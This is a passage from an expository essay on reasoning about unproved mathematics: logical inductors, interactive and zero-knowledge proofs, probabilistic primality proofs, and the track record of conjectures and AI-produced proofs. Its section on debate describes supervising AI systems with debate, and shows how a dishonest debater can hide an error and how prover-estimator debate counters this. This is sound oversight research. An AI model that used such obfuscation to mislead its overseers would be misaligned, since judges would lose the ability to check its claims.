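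Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≳ p × Eₙ(w),

where 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "is at least, up to an error that goes to 0". If Eₙ(w) doesn't itself shrink toward 0, we can divide both sides by it. The result says roughly that the inductor's present credence in φₙ, on the supposition that its later credence will be above p, is at least p. Even if it now considers φₙ unlikely, its credence on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% sure is at least about 0.95.

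This resembles Total Trust for a single sentence. A companion theorem covers other quantities between 0 and 1, such as the value of a bundle of goods. If the inductor supposes that it will later value the bundle at more than 70 cents, its present estimate of the value equals the later estimate it expects in those cases. Both results hold even though the inductor cannot identify everything that follows from its axioms.

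### A sentence about its own future price

The theorem would be false without the weight w. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence T that amounts to "the price of T on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the price on that day is 50 cents or more, T is false, so the inductor's credence in T conditional on such a price should be 0. Credal reflection would require it to be at least 0.5.

T is a different sort of exception from Christensen's and Talbott's, because it involves no drug or memory lapse. It is not a counterexample to Briggs's qualified principle, because nobody can meet the principle's conditions for T. Suppose someone is certain what her credence in the corresponding sentence about herself will be after each thing she might learn, and certain that she will reach it by conditionalization. If she learns something that will leave her credence below 0.5, she can already tell that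 the sentence is true in that case, so her credence should be 1. If it will leave her credence at 0.5 or above, she can tell that the sentence is false, so her credence should be 0. Either way, the credence she should end up with contradicts the one she was certain she would have.

On day f(n), traders buy T if its price is below 50 cents and sell it if it is above. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of such sentences approaches 50 cents as n increases. The price gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The article compares this to a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". Becoming confident that the claim is true should lower your confidence in it, and becoming confident that it is false should raise it. You end up so close to 80% that you can't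 predict the scanner's reading.

The blurred version of self-trust gives sensible results for T at any threshold. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.001, later prices just below and just above 50 cents both get full weight. The inductor assigns T a probability of about 50%, which is above 0.49. If p is exactly 0.5, only prices above 50 cents get any weight, and T is false at all of those prices. But with δ at 0.001, a later price of 50.0001 cents gets a weight of only 0.001. Both sides of the inequality are then close to 0, so the theorem still holds.

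The exact version would matter to anyone who left a decision about T to the later inductor. Suppose the inductor is told to buy a share of T for 50 cents whenever it values T at 50 cents or more. It would then buy exactly when T is false and lose 50 cents each time, no matter how close its price was to 50 cents. If it instead bought a fraction of a share that rose gradually with the price, its losses would shrink toward zero. An inductor should therefore trust its later prices, but it should not always let a choice depend on whether they are above or below an exact threshold.

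### A probability function that describes itself

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász used a similar blur in 2013 to show that a single probability function can describe itself almost perfectly. They considered a language that can express claims about the function's own values, such as "P(φ) is between 0.3 and 0.4". Alfred Tarski had shown that no consistent system containing arithmetic can define truth exactly for its own language. For probability, the four asked for something a little less than an exact definition. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

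if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The function then assigns probability 1 to P(φ) being within any positive margin of its actual value, but it may not assign probability 1 to the exact value. The sentence L, which is equivalent to "P(L) is less than 0.5", shows why this uncertainty is necessary.

1. Suppose P(L) is 0.4. The function is then certain that P(L) is between 0.3 and 0.5, which implies L, so P(L) should be 1.
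2. Suppose P(L) is 0.6. The function is then certain that P(L) is above 0.5, which implies that L is false, so P(L) should be 0.
3. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.5. If the function were also certain that P(L) is exactly 0.5, it would be certain that L is false, and P(L) would have to be 0.

So P(L) is 0.5, and the function gives even odds that P(L) is below 0.5 by less than any ordinary fraction. It can do so for the same reason that PA cannot rule out infinite "numbers".

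The four used a generalization of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a coherent function of this kind exists. But no computer can calculate it, and because it is coherent, it assigns probability 1 to every theorem. The result shows that self-description need not lead to paradox, but it offers no guidance on what a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking should believe. Logical inductors have a computable counterpart of the result. In the long run, if the price of φₙ on day n lies clearly between two values, the inductor is nearly certain on that same day that the price lies between them.

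A reasoner who knows its own credences accurately has little room to doubt them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a doctor who has just made a diagnosis when somebody points out that she has not slept for 36 hours. If her credence in the diagnosis is 0.9, it seems she should think that this is too high. But if she is coherent and knows her credences perfectly, supposing that her credence is 0.9 adds no information, so her credence given that supposition is still 0.9. The entry describes this result as unsatisfactory, because evidence of impaired judgment seems to make self-doubt rational. The same problem arises for a mathematician who finishes checking a long proof at 3 a.m. She can reasonably think her credence is too high before she has worked out what it should be, but a model with perfect self-knowledge cannot represent that state.

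### Estimates from incomplete arguments

Prices in a logical inductor come from competition between traders and don't show which considerations support a claim. In their 2022 article on the presumption of independence, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to stay closer to how mathematicians reason without proofs. They looked for a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns an estimate. The program would treat two quantities as independent until one of the arguments showed a connection.

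Suppose we want to know how often a number n near 10¹⁸ and the number n + 2 are both prime. About one number in 41 of that size is prime. If we treat the two as independent, both are prime about once in 1,700 cases. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, and accounting for this doubles the estimate to about one in 860. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it to about one in 1,150. Each argument improves the estimate, but none proves anything about how many such pairs there are.

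Christiano, Neyman and Xu described methods that work for some kinds of calculation, such as those built from sums and products. They didn't find a general estimator that met all their requirements, and they left open whether one exists.

In 2024 the three of them, with Jacob Hilton and Andrea Lincoln, argued that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of a quantity Y from a list of arguments Π, and let Π⁺ be a longer list that includes Π. One of their conditions is

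G(G(Y | Π⁺) | Π) = G(Y | Π).

If the estimator uses its present arguments to predict what its estimate will be after it considers more arguments, the prediction should equal its present estimate. This is the counterpart of the inductor's result about expected later prices. If the estimator could predict that considering divisibility by small numbers would raise its estimate for prime pairs, it should raise that estimate immediately.

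Logical inductors provably satisfy the corresponding condition, but it is only a proposed requirement for heuristic estimators, and it can be hard to determine whether a particular estimator meets it. The five researchers also considered a more testable requirement, that the estimator's errors average to zero over a chosen range of problems. They found obstacles to meeting even this requirement for two kinds of estimation problem.

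Löb's theorem might not prevent such an estimator from trusting itself. Löb's proof starts from "if φ is provable, then φ", which rules out even one false theorem. The estimator's condition requires only that its present estimate match its expected later one, so individual estimates can be wrong. Löb's proof also relies on a sentence staying proved. PA proves K at line 10 and can use □K as a premise from line 11 on. An estimator that gave K a high value could lower it after considering the rest of the argument, as we lowered the figure for prime pairs after considering divisibility by 3. But these differences are only a reason to hope. An estimator that accepts formal proofs as arguments must give a value of 1 to every sentence it has seen proved. Without a general estimator to examine, nobody can confirm that this requirement is compatible with the condition for sentences about the estimator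 itself.

### How much reflective consistency this provides

The agent that acts only on PA proofs is not reflectively consistent, because it cannot approve a copy of itself. A logical inductor does better with regard to belief, because it expects its later credences to be at least as good a guide as its present ones. It therefore has no reason, by its own standards, to stop thinking.

The self-trust theorem supplies a weaker form of the premise that the PA agent needed. Suppose an agent builds successors that act only when their credence that the action is safe is above 0.99. The sentence "the action taken on day f(n) is safe" covers whatever action they choose. If the successors' credences are the inductor's own later prices, then in the long run the agent's present credence in that sentence, given a later price above 0.99, is at least about 0.99. Unlike proofs in a sound system, this assurance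 weakens as actions accumulate. If a hundred such actions each carried an independent 1% risk, they would all be safe only about 37% of the time.

Reflective consistency also depends on what a reasoner would choose, but a logical inductor doesn't choose between ways of reasoning. The theorems compare its current probabilities with its later ones. They don't show that it would prefer its own algorithm to another, or that an agent using its probabilities would choose to keep them.

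The guarantees also concern the long run, so they offer limited help to a person who expects to change her axioms. Suppose the mathematician expects to accept a new axiom by next year that settles φ. If the axiom were added to an inductor's list of theorems one day, the inductor's later prices would take it into account. But the guarantees don't cover any particular day, including the day before the change. Afterwards, the inductor would trust its prices because it treats everything on the list as true, and it would do the same if the new axiom were false.

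## Can a weaker reasoner check a claim it could not prove?

Deferring to a more capable reasoner usually requires some trust in its judgment. For some mathematical claims, a person doesn't need that trust, because they can ask questions that the other reasoner could answer reliably only if the claim were true.

The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some pairs. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Anyone who knows the right renaming can prove this by writing it down. Proving that two graphs are not isomorphic is harder. Two graphs with 50 points each have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renamings, and although there are much better methods than trying them all, nobody knows how to write a short proof for every non-isomorphic pair.

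Suppose a prover claims that two graphs, A and B, are not isomorphic. The person checking the claim doesn't trust the prover and could not settle the question herself. She can proceed as follows:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renames the points of that graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover has to say which graph she started from.
4. She repeats this 20 times and accepts the claim only if every answer is right.

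If the claim is true, each shuffled graph is isomorphic to only one of the two originals, and a capable enough prover can always tell which. If the claim is false, a random shuffle of A is indistinguishable from a random shuffle of B, so even a prover with unlimited time can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576.

This is the chance that the prover would pass if the claim were false. The checker's confidence should also depend on her initial credence in the claim. If that was 0.001, the 20 answers should raise it to about 0.999, and ten more would raise it to 0.999999.

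### How far such exchanges can reach

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In these exchanges, a capable prover can almost always convince the checker of a true claim, and no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing her of a false one. The checker's work must not exceed some fixed power of the claim's length.

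The checker's random choices are essential. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson point out in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that without them, interactive proofs can establish only what short written proofs can, because the prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance. Keeping the choices secret matters less than the graph example suggests. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that another exchange, with at most two more messages, can establish the same claims even if the prover sees all the checker's coin tosses.

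Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that a checker can verify in this way exactly those claims that a computer could settle with a limited amount of memory, however long it took. The limit on memory is again a fixed power of the claim's length. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 14*, call it surprising that a checker who asks random questions can verify as much as an opponent who always finds the best challenge.

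For example, a prover might claim that φ has no PA proof of up to a million symbols. The number of strings to rule out has more than a million digits, but a computer can check them one at a time, reusing the same memory. By Shamir's theorem, the prover could therefore convince a checker that takes at most some fixed power of a million steps. This doesn't help with the sentence S, which denies that it has a proof shorter than a googol symbols, because a power of a googol is far too many steps.

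The theorem also covers the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. A computer needs little memory to find a single digit of π, so the checker's work depends on the 101 digits of 10¹⁰⁰, not on the size of that number. But no real prover could take part, because it would still have to compute the digit.

### The sum-check protocol

The main tool behind Shamir's theorem lets a checker confirm the sum of a polynomial's values without adding them up. The notes *Sum-Check protocol* use the polynomial x + y, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. Its four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the total is 4. Suppose a dishonest prover says the total is 5. The prover and checker replace each number with its remainder after division by 101, so every number lies between 0 and 100.

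| Step | Honest reply | The liar's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Add up over y only, leaving a formula in x | 2x + 1 (values at 0 and 1 total 4) | 3x + 1 (values at 0 and 1 total 5) |
| The checker picks x = 7 at random | 15 | 22 |
| Give a formula in y for x = 7 | y + 7 (values at 0 and 1 total 15) | 2y + 10 (values at 0 and 1 total 22) |
| The checker picks y = 40 at random | 47 | 90 |

The checker then calculates 7 + 40 = 47 herself and rejects the claim. The liar could not send the correct formula in the first step because its values don't add up to 5. After sending a false formula, the liar has to defend a false number in each following step until the checker can calculate the answer.

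The liar escapes only if the checker picks a number where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different formulas of this simple form agree for at most one value, so the liar's total chance of escape is less than 2%. More generally, two different polynomials of degree d agree in at most d places, because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots (Katz, *The Sum-Check Protocol and Applications*). If the checker picks from a much larger range of numbers, the liar's chance of escape becomes negligible.

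With only two variables, the checker could just as easily add up the four values. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ values, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds, and she has to calculate just one value of the polynomial herself.

To apply this to logic, we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "A and B" with A × B and "not A" with 1 − A. This turns a logical formula into a polynomial whose values, summed over all inputs of 0s and 1s, give the number of inputs that make the formula true. If the formula is true exactly when its input is a PA proof of φ, then saying that φ has no PA proof up to a certain length means that the sum is 0.

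According to the course notes *Lecture Notes 22*, a 1987 result by Lance Fortnow and Sipser suggested that interactive proofs might not be much more powerful than written ones. On December 13, 1989, Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed how to verify counts like these. Thirteen days later, Shamir extended the method to everything a computer can settle with limited memory.

### Convincing someone without showing the proof

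Suppose the prover knows a renaming that turns A into B and wants to convince the checker that the graphs are isomorphic without revealing the renaming. In each round it shuffles A to make a new graph C. The checker tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for a renaming that turns C into A or one that turns C into B. If A and B are isomorphic, the prover can always provide the one she asks for. If they are not, C is isomorphic to at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time.

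In each round, the checker sees only a random shuffle of A or B and the renaming that undoes it, both of which she could have produced herself. She therefore learns nothing about how to turn A into B. This is a zero-knowledge proof, meaning that after the exchange she can efficiently work out only what she could have worked out if she had already been sure that the claim was true.

Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that if secure encryption exists, every claim with a short written proof also has a zero-knowledge proof. "φ has a PA proof of up to a million symbols" is a claim of this kind. Someone who had that PA proof could make other people nearly certain of □φ without showing them any of it. They would still need to trust PA to get from □φ to φ. A prover could also convince a checker that ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, but this would give the checker no reason to trust ZFC's axioms.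 With this method, she doesn't have to trust a faster reasoner's honesty, but she still has no help in deciding whether a stronger reasoner's axioms are true.

A record of the exchange should not convince anyone who wasn't there. The checker could have forged it by choosing each request first and then shuffling whichever graph would let her answer it.

### Primality tests and proof checkers

Sometimes a person can get the same kind of near-certainty without a prover. Gary Miller and Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers has no rare exceptions, unlike the test with remainders of aⁿ⁻¹. For every odd composite number n, at least three quarters of the smaller positive numbers are "witnesses", and a quick calculation with any witness proves that n is composite. A prime has no witnesses. A composite number therefore has at most a 1 in 4 chance of passing a round with a randomly chosen number,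 and less than a one in a million chance of passing ten such rounds.

As with the graphs, the starting credence matters. Only about 1 in 690 numbers with 300 digits is prime. If someone picks one at random and it passes ten rounds, the chance that it is composite could still be as high as 1 in 1,500. Passing another ten rounds would reduce that to less than one in a billion. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, notes that we should say such a number "is probably a prime" rather than "is a probable prime", because being a probable prime is not a mathematical property.

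A person who cannot follow a full formal proof can have a computer check it. The checking program only has to apply the proof system's rules, so it can be short enough for people to inspect carefully, even if the proof is very long and comes from an untrusted source. The person still has to trust the program and the machine it runs on, and make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wrote a Lean 4 version of one of the theorems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Its constants differ from those in the article, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

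A proof checker has to read the whole proof, so it could never finish checking the PA proof of S. When it can finish checking a proof, the result doesn't depend on chance, and anyone with a copy can repeat the check.

### Should mathematicians accept probabilistic proofs?

Mathematicians generally do not accept a Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for refusing. His main example was a way of using DNA to show that no route through a network of one-way links visits every point exactly once. The experimenter makes strands of DNA that stand for the points and links, mixes many copies in a test tube, and removes every strand that does not represent a complete route. Any strand that remains shows that there is such a route, and if none remain, there very probably isn't one.

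Fallis considered several ways in which ordinary proofs might be better and found that none of them separates the proofs mathematicians accept from the ones they reject:

- Ordinary proofs are not always more certain. The classification of the finite simple groups, a large theorem in algebra, takes up about 10,000 pages and almost certainly contains some invalid steps, while a few more rounds can make the error in a primality test as small as we like.
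- A test can give the wrong answer even if nobody makes a mistake, whereas a complete deductive proof from true axioms cannot. But mathematicians also accept proofs with missing steps. When Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, he only sketched the proof.
- Long proofs, like tests, depend on paper or computers to store the intermediate results correctly.

Goodman (2003), in *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics*, quotes Fallis's point that for finite claims, evidence that a claim is true is also evidence that it has a proof, so a written proof cannot be better simply because it shows that a proof exists. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a mailing list message, Fallis wrote that he was inclined to think the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, should publish results confirmed this way.

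Easwaran grants Fallis's points but thinks he overlooked what Easwaran calls transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert who reads it can become convinced by considering each step, without relying on the author's word. A long proof with routine gaps can be transferable, but a Miller–Rabin test is not. The author can publish the numbers she tried, but the reader cannot tell whether she chose them at random. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite n may fail to reveal that n is composite, so a dishonest author could often find a hundred of them and list only those.

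Requiring everyone to use the same list of numbers, such as successive digits of π, would not fully solve the problem, since an author who could use any prime from some set could search for a composite number that passes with that list. A reader could rerun the test with her own random numbers, but she would be gathering new evidence, as a scientist does when repeating an experiment. Easwaran regards computer proofs as a borderline case, because the reader can repeat the program's steps but has to rely on a machine to do it.

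Transferability explains what mathematicians accept, and it benefits the whole community, which can recheck old arguments when its standards change. But Easwaran says it matters to a mathematician only as a member of that community, not when she is deciding what to believe, and he leaves open whether journals should require it. So his reply gives someone who has run the test herself no reason to have low credence in the result.

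*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* raises a different objection. If a person could know from such a test that a number is prime, she could also know, from the odds alone, some claims that resemble "this lottery ticket will lose", and most epistemologists deny that anyone can know these. Easwaran thinks the cases differ, because the odds in a lottery are the same whether or not the ticket loses, while the result of the test depends on whether the number is prime. Even if the objection succeeds, it concerns only knowledge, and a person can reasonably be almost certain that a ticket will lose without knowing it.

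She can also reasonably accept the result and use it as a premise. Small doubts add up when she combines several likely conjectures, but after 50 rounds a composite number's chance of passing is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so she could use thousands of such results in a single argument with almost no added risk.

### Debate before a weak judge

The sum-check protocol needs an exact description of the calculation, because the checker has to turn it into a polynomial. The protocol doesn't work if some steps are human judgments, such as whether a contract clause is correct. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that no single-prover method can handle every calculation that includes such judgments. The paper gives a method for calculations whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the judgments were wrong, so the checker can test a few and ignore the rest.

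In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides before a human judge. In a simple version, one debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a step that is supposedly wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a billion elementary steps, a bound in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) implies that the judge has to read only about 33 bits, 30 to identify the step and three for its result and two inputs. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the number of human judgments need not grow with the length of the argument, and that an honest debater with limited time can beat a dishonest one with unlimited time. Their result assumes that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately and can write out the whole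 argument in steps that a person could check.

If the debaters don't write everything out, a dishonest one can hide a mistake. Suppose he claims that the product of two enormous primes is prime. He divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a Miller–Rabin test that he is wrong, but his opponent can't find the range that contains a factor. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) have the opponent give a probability for each part of the argument instead of finding the mistake. The first debater then scores only by showing in which direction a probability is wrong, which he can't do if he doesn't know where the factor is either. An honest opponent can therefore avoid losing, on average, with somewhat more computation than he uses. An honest first debater can win only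 if he can answer every part correctly and small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The first version of the main theorem contained an error, which three later co-authors found and fixed.

### What an expected proof lacks

An interactive proof or a debate requires a more capable reasoner who exists now and answers questions. A primality test doesn't need one, but somebody still has to run the test, and a proof checker needs a proof to check. A person who believes a claim because her later self would prove it can't question that later self yet, and she has no test result or proof.

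Suppose her credence that A and B are not isomorphic is 0.6. She should expect a capable prover to pass the test with probability 0.6, plus less than one in a million for lucky guesses. That expectation gives her no reason to change her credence, but 20 correct answers would raise it to 0.9999994. Imagining the answers wouldn't help, because she knows which graph she shuffled each time and could imagine the right answer even if A and B were isomorphic.

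## How far has trust in expected proofs been borne out in mathematics?

Mathematicians often believe a claim for decades without a proof. Some of these claims have turned out to be true and others false. This record gives a rough idea of how reliable such confidence is when there is no proof to read and nobody to question.

### What researchers believe about P and NP

The computer scientist William Gasarch (2002) asked 100 people about P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve. He repeated the poll in 2012 and 2019, and the blog post *Guess Which Way?* (2024) lists the shares who thought the conjecture was true.

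| Year | Respondents | Share who believed P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 61% |
| 2012 | 152 | 83% |
| 2019 | 124 | 88% |

Among the 2019 respondents who, in Gasarch's judgment, had thought about the problem a lot, the share was 99%.

The respondents were not a random sample. For the first poll, Gasarch posted to newsgroups, emailed theorists whose addresses he had, and asked the staff of *SIGACT News*, a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. In 2002, 22 respondents gave no opinion, so the share could have risen later just because fewer were undecided.

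The shares also don't measure how confident the respondents were. The 88% who believed the conjecture could all have been nearly certain of it or only slightly inclined to believe it. The 124 answers aren't independent pieces of evidence either, because the respondents had mostly learned from the same textbooks and knew about the same failed attempts.

Much of the evidence for P ≠ NP is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for any of the hardest problems in NP. One such algorithm would prove that P = NP, while a proof of P ≠ NP has to rule out every possible one. The lack of either proof therefore favors P ≠ NP, as the lack of a known counterexample favors the Goldbach conjecture.

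Nobody can score the answers to the polls' main question yet, but the 2002 poll also asked when it would be resolved. Of the 79 people who answered directly, 5 expected a resolution by 2009 and another 12 between 2010 and 2019, and all 17 were wrong.

Announced proofs have done even worse. Gerhard Woeginger kept a public list of claims to have settled whether P = NP, and *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) counts 116 of them up to September 2016. In 62 the author claimed that P = NP, and in 49 that P ≠ NP. At least 49 of the claims must be wrong whichever is true, and researchers in the field have accepted none of them. An announced proof is therefore very weak evidence here unless one knows something about the person announcing it.

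The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief closely related to P ≠ NP, may already have failed. According to the hypothesis, any algorithm that decides whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes it as long assumed to be true. On October 26, 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved it, and released the model's output for experts to study. If the disproof is correct, P ≠ NP could still be true, since an algorithm can beat exponential growth and still be too slow to count as fast. But researchers had believed both conjectures partly because nobody had found a good enough algorithm, and that evidence would have misled them about the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

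### Conjectures that held and conjectures that failed

Fermat's last theorem is the claim that for any whole number n above 2, the nth powers of two positive whole numbers never add up to the nth power of another. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof in about 1637, though he almost certainly did not. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to help confirm the theorem for every n up to 4 million. Andrew Wiles announced a proof that year, but a referee found a gap in it, which Wiles repaired in 1994 with Richard Taylor's help. Those who had expected a proof were right, although it was premature to treat the 1993 announcement as a finished proof.

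Henri Poincaré had one success and one failure on almost the same question. In 1900 he claimed that a certain test was enough to identify a three-dimensional sphere, but in 1904 he found a different space that also passes it. He then asked whether a stricter test would work: checking that every loop in the space can shrink to a point. The claim that this test works became the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003.

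Other beliefs turned out to be false despite much numerical support. The logarithmic integral, li(x), is a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The estimate is too high for every large number anyone has tried, and many people assumed it always would be. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the true count overtakes it infinitely often.

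Franz Mertens proposed another such conjecture in 1897. He considered the whole numbers up to x that have no repeated prime factor, and conjectured that the count with an even number of prime factors never differs by more than √x from the count with an odd number. Computers had confirmed this for billions of values when Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele refuted it in 1985. Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that for n above 2, it takes at least n positive nth powers to add up to another nth power.

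| Conjecture | Who refuted it | Smallest counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| The prime count stays below li(x) | Littlewood, 1914 | Unknown, but between 10¹⁹ and about 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ |
| Mertens | Odlyzko and te Riele, 1985 | Unknown, but above 10¹⁶ and below a number with about 7 × 10³⁹ digits |
| Euler, for fifth powers | Lander and Parkin, 1966 | 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵ |
| Euler, for fourth powers | Elkies, 1988 | 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴ |

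Euler's conjecture stood for so long because nobody had been able to search very far. A computer found the counterexample with fifth powers by trying small numbers. No search could have refuted the other two. The prime count swings around an average that is below li(x) by roughly √x/ln x. Littlewood showed that the largest swings outgrow this gap by a factor at least proportional to ln ln ln x. That quantity grows without bound, but it barely changes over the range anyone could check. It is only about 1.3 when x is 10¹⁸ and 1.9 when x is 10³¹⁶.

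Specialists had better evidence about Mertens's conjecture than the calculations provided. Albert Ingham showed in 1942 that the conjecture would require an unlikely pattern in the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes. Many number theorists therefore doubted it decades before anyone refuted it.

These examples show that a claim can be false even after billions of cases have been confirmed. They don't show how often this happens, because people tend to retell surprising failures and difficult successes. To estimate a rate, we would need a list of conjectures made before any were settled, with a record of what experts thought of each. Nobody seems to have compiled one. *Guess Which Way?* asks whether problems usually turn out as people guessed, but it answers with examples such as the four-color theorem.

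The closest thing to a large sample is OpenAI's October 2026 results on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 78 counterexamples among them, or 21%. The share of results that contradicted expert opinion could be lower, because experts may have expected some of the counterexamples, or higher, because a general argument can also refute a conjecture. The sample is also far from random. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the ones it settled may have had unusually short proofs or small counterexamples.

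### Relying on a theorem before it has a proof

In 1885 Thomas Stieltjes claimed to have proved a weaker version of what Mertens later conjectured, with some fixed multiple of √x as the bound. The claim implies the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on a single line. Stieltjes died in 1894 without publishing a proof. When Jacques Hadamard proved a major theorem about the distribution of primes in 1896, he credited Stieltjes with proving the hypothesis but noted that the proof had never appeared. Hadamard relied instead on a weaker fact that he could prove himself. This was wise, because most specialists now think the bound Stieltjes claimed is false.

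Later number theorists treated the Riemann hypothesis in much the same way. Most believed it but stated it as an explicit assumption in any theorem that depended on it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, depend on a broader version, the generalized Riemann hypothesis. One such result is Gary Miller's original 1976 test for primes. If the generalized hypothesis is true, trying every possible witness up to 2(ln n)² determines whether n is prime. For a 300-digit number, that takes fewer than a million trials and involves no chance.

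Proving theorems that assume an unproved conjecture separates credence from acceptance. A number theorist can be 95% sure of the Riemann hypothesis and spend years working out its consequences. Her theorems will still be correct if the hypothesis turns out to be false, because each one includes it as an assumption.

Mathematicians were less careful about the classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra with a 10,000-page proof. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the proof was complete. He thought Geoffrey Mason had dealt with one large remaining case, but Mason's manuscript was unfinished and he never published it. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith proved that case in 2004, in two volumes with more than 1,200 pages. In the meantime, other mathematicians used the classification in their own proofs, many of them unaware of the gap. Their trust turned out to be justified,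 but if the missing case had contained an unknown group, they would have had to recheck everything that relied on the classification.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

By the four-color theorem, four colors are enough to color any map on a flat surface so that neighboring regions have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake in it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and checked them with more than 1,000 hours of computer time, a check that no person could read through in full.

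The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof is supposed to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can check every step. Mathematicians accepted the four-color theorem partly because they trusted a computer, much as physicists trust an instrument. Tymoczko argued that if the theorem counts as proved, then mathematical knowledge can rest partly on experiment.

Tyler Burge replied in 1998 that relying on a computer need not make the knowledge empirical. A person reading an ordinary proof has to use her eyes, but seeing the page only gives her access to the argument and is not part of her evidence for the theorem. Burge thought that messages from other people and from computers can work the same way. On his view, a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true, unless she has reason to doubt it.

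Burge's argument is about the kind of knowledge a person gets from a computer, not about how reliable the computer is. If a program gives one wrong answer in a thousand, someone who relies on it runs the same risk of error whether or not we call her knowledge empirical. She also loses her entitlement to believe its answers once she has a reason for doubt, such as a series of mistakes by the same source.

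The trust was justified for the four-color theorem. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in which a proof checker had verified every step, including the part that Appel and Haken had checked with their own programs.

The Kepler conjecture followed a similar course. Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of text with long computer calculations. After four years, a panel of 12 referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. Hales also led a project to put the whole proof in a form that a computer could check, which took until 2014. He and his colleagues corrected some mistakes in the original, but the theorem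 stood. For someone who shared the referees' confidence, more than a decade of extra work could raise her credence by at most 0.01.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1991 that mathematicians depend on trust even without computers. One of his examples was Louis de Branges's 1984 proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, a claim about certain functions of complex numbers. De Branges needed an inequality that he could not prove. Walter Gautschi tested it numerically for him, Richard Askey recognized it as a result he had already published with George Gasper, and a group in Leningrad spent months confirming the rest. Someone who learns a theorem from a colleague must assume the colleague is honest, competent, careful and aware of the limits of what she knows, and can usually check this only by asking other colleagues. Hardwig concluded that trust is often more basic than evidence, because without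 it people could not get most of the evidence they have.

### Proofs written by machines

Unlike Hardwig's colleagues, who had reputations, a new AI model has hardly any record, and early claims about such models were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers with solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

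Seven months later, in May 2026, the company had an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture that Erdős made in 1946 (mentioned in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). The conjecture limited how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

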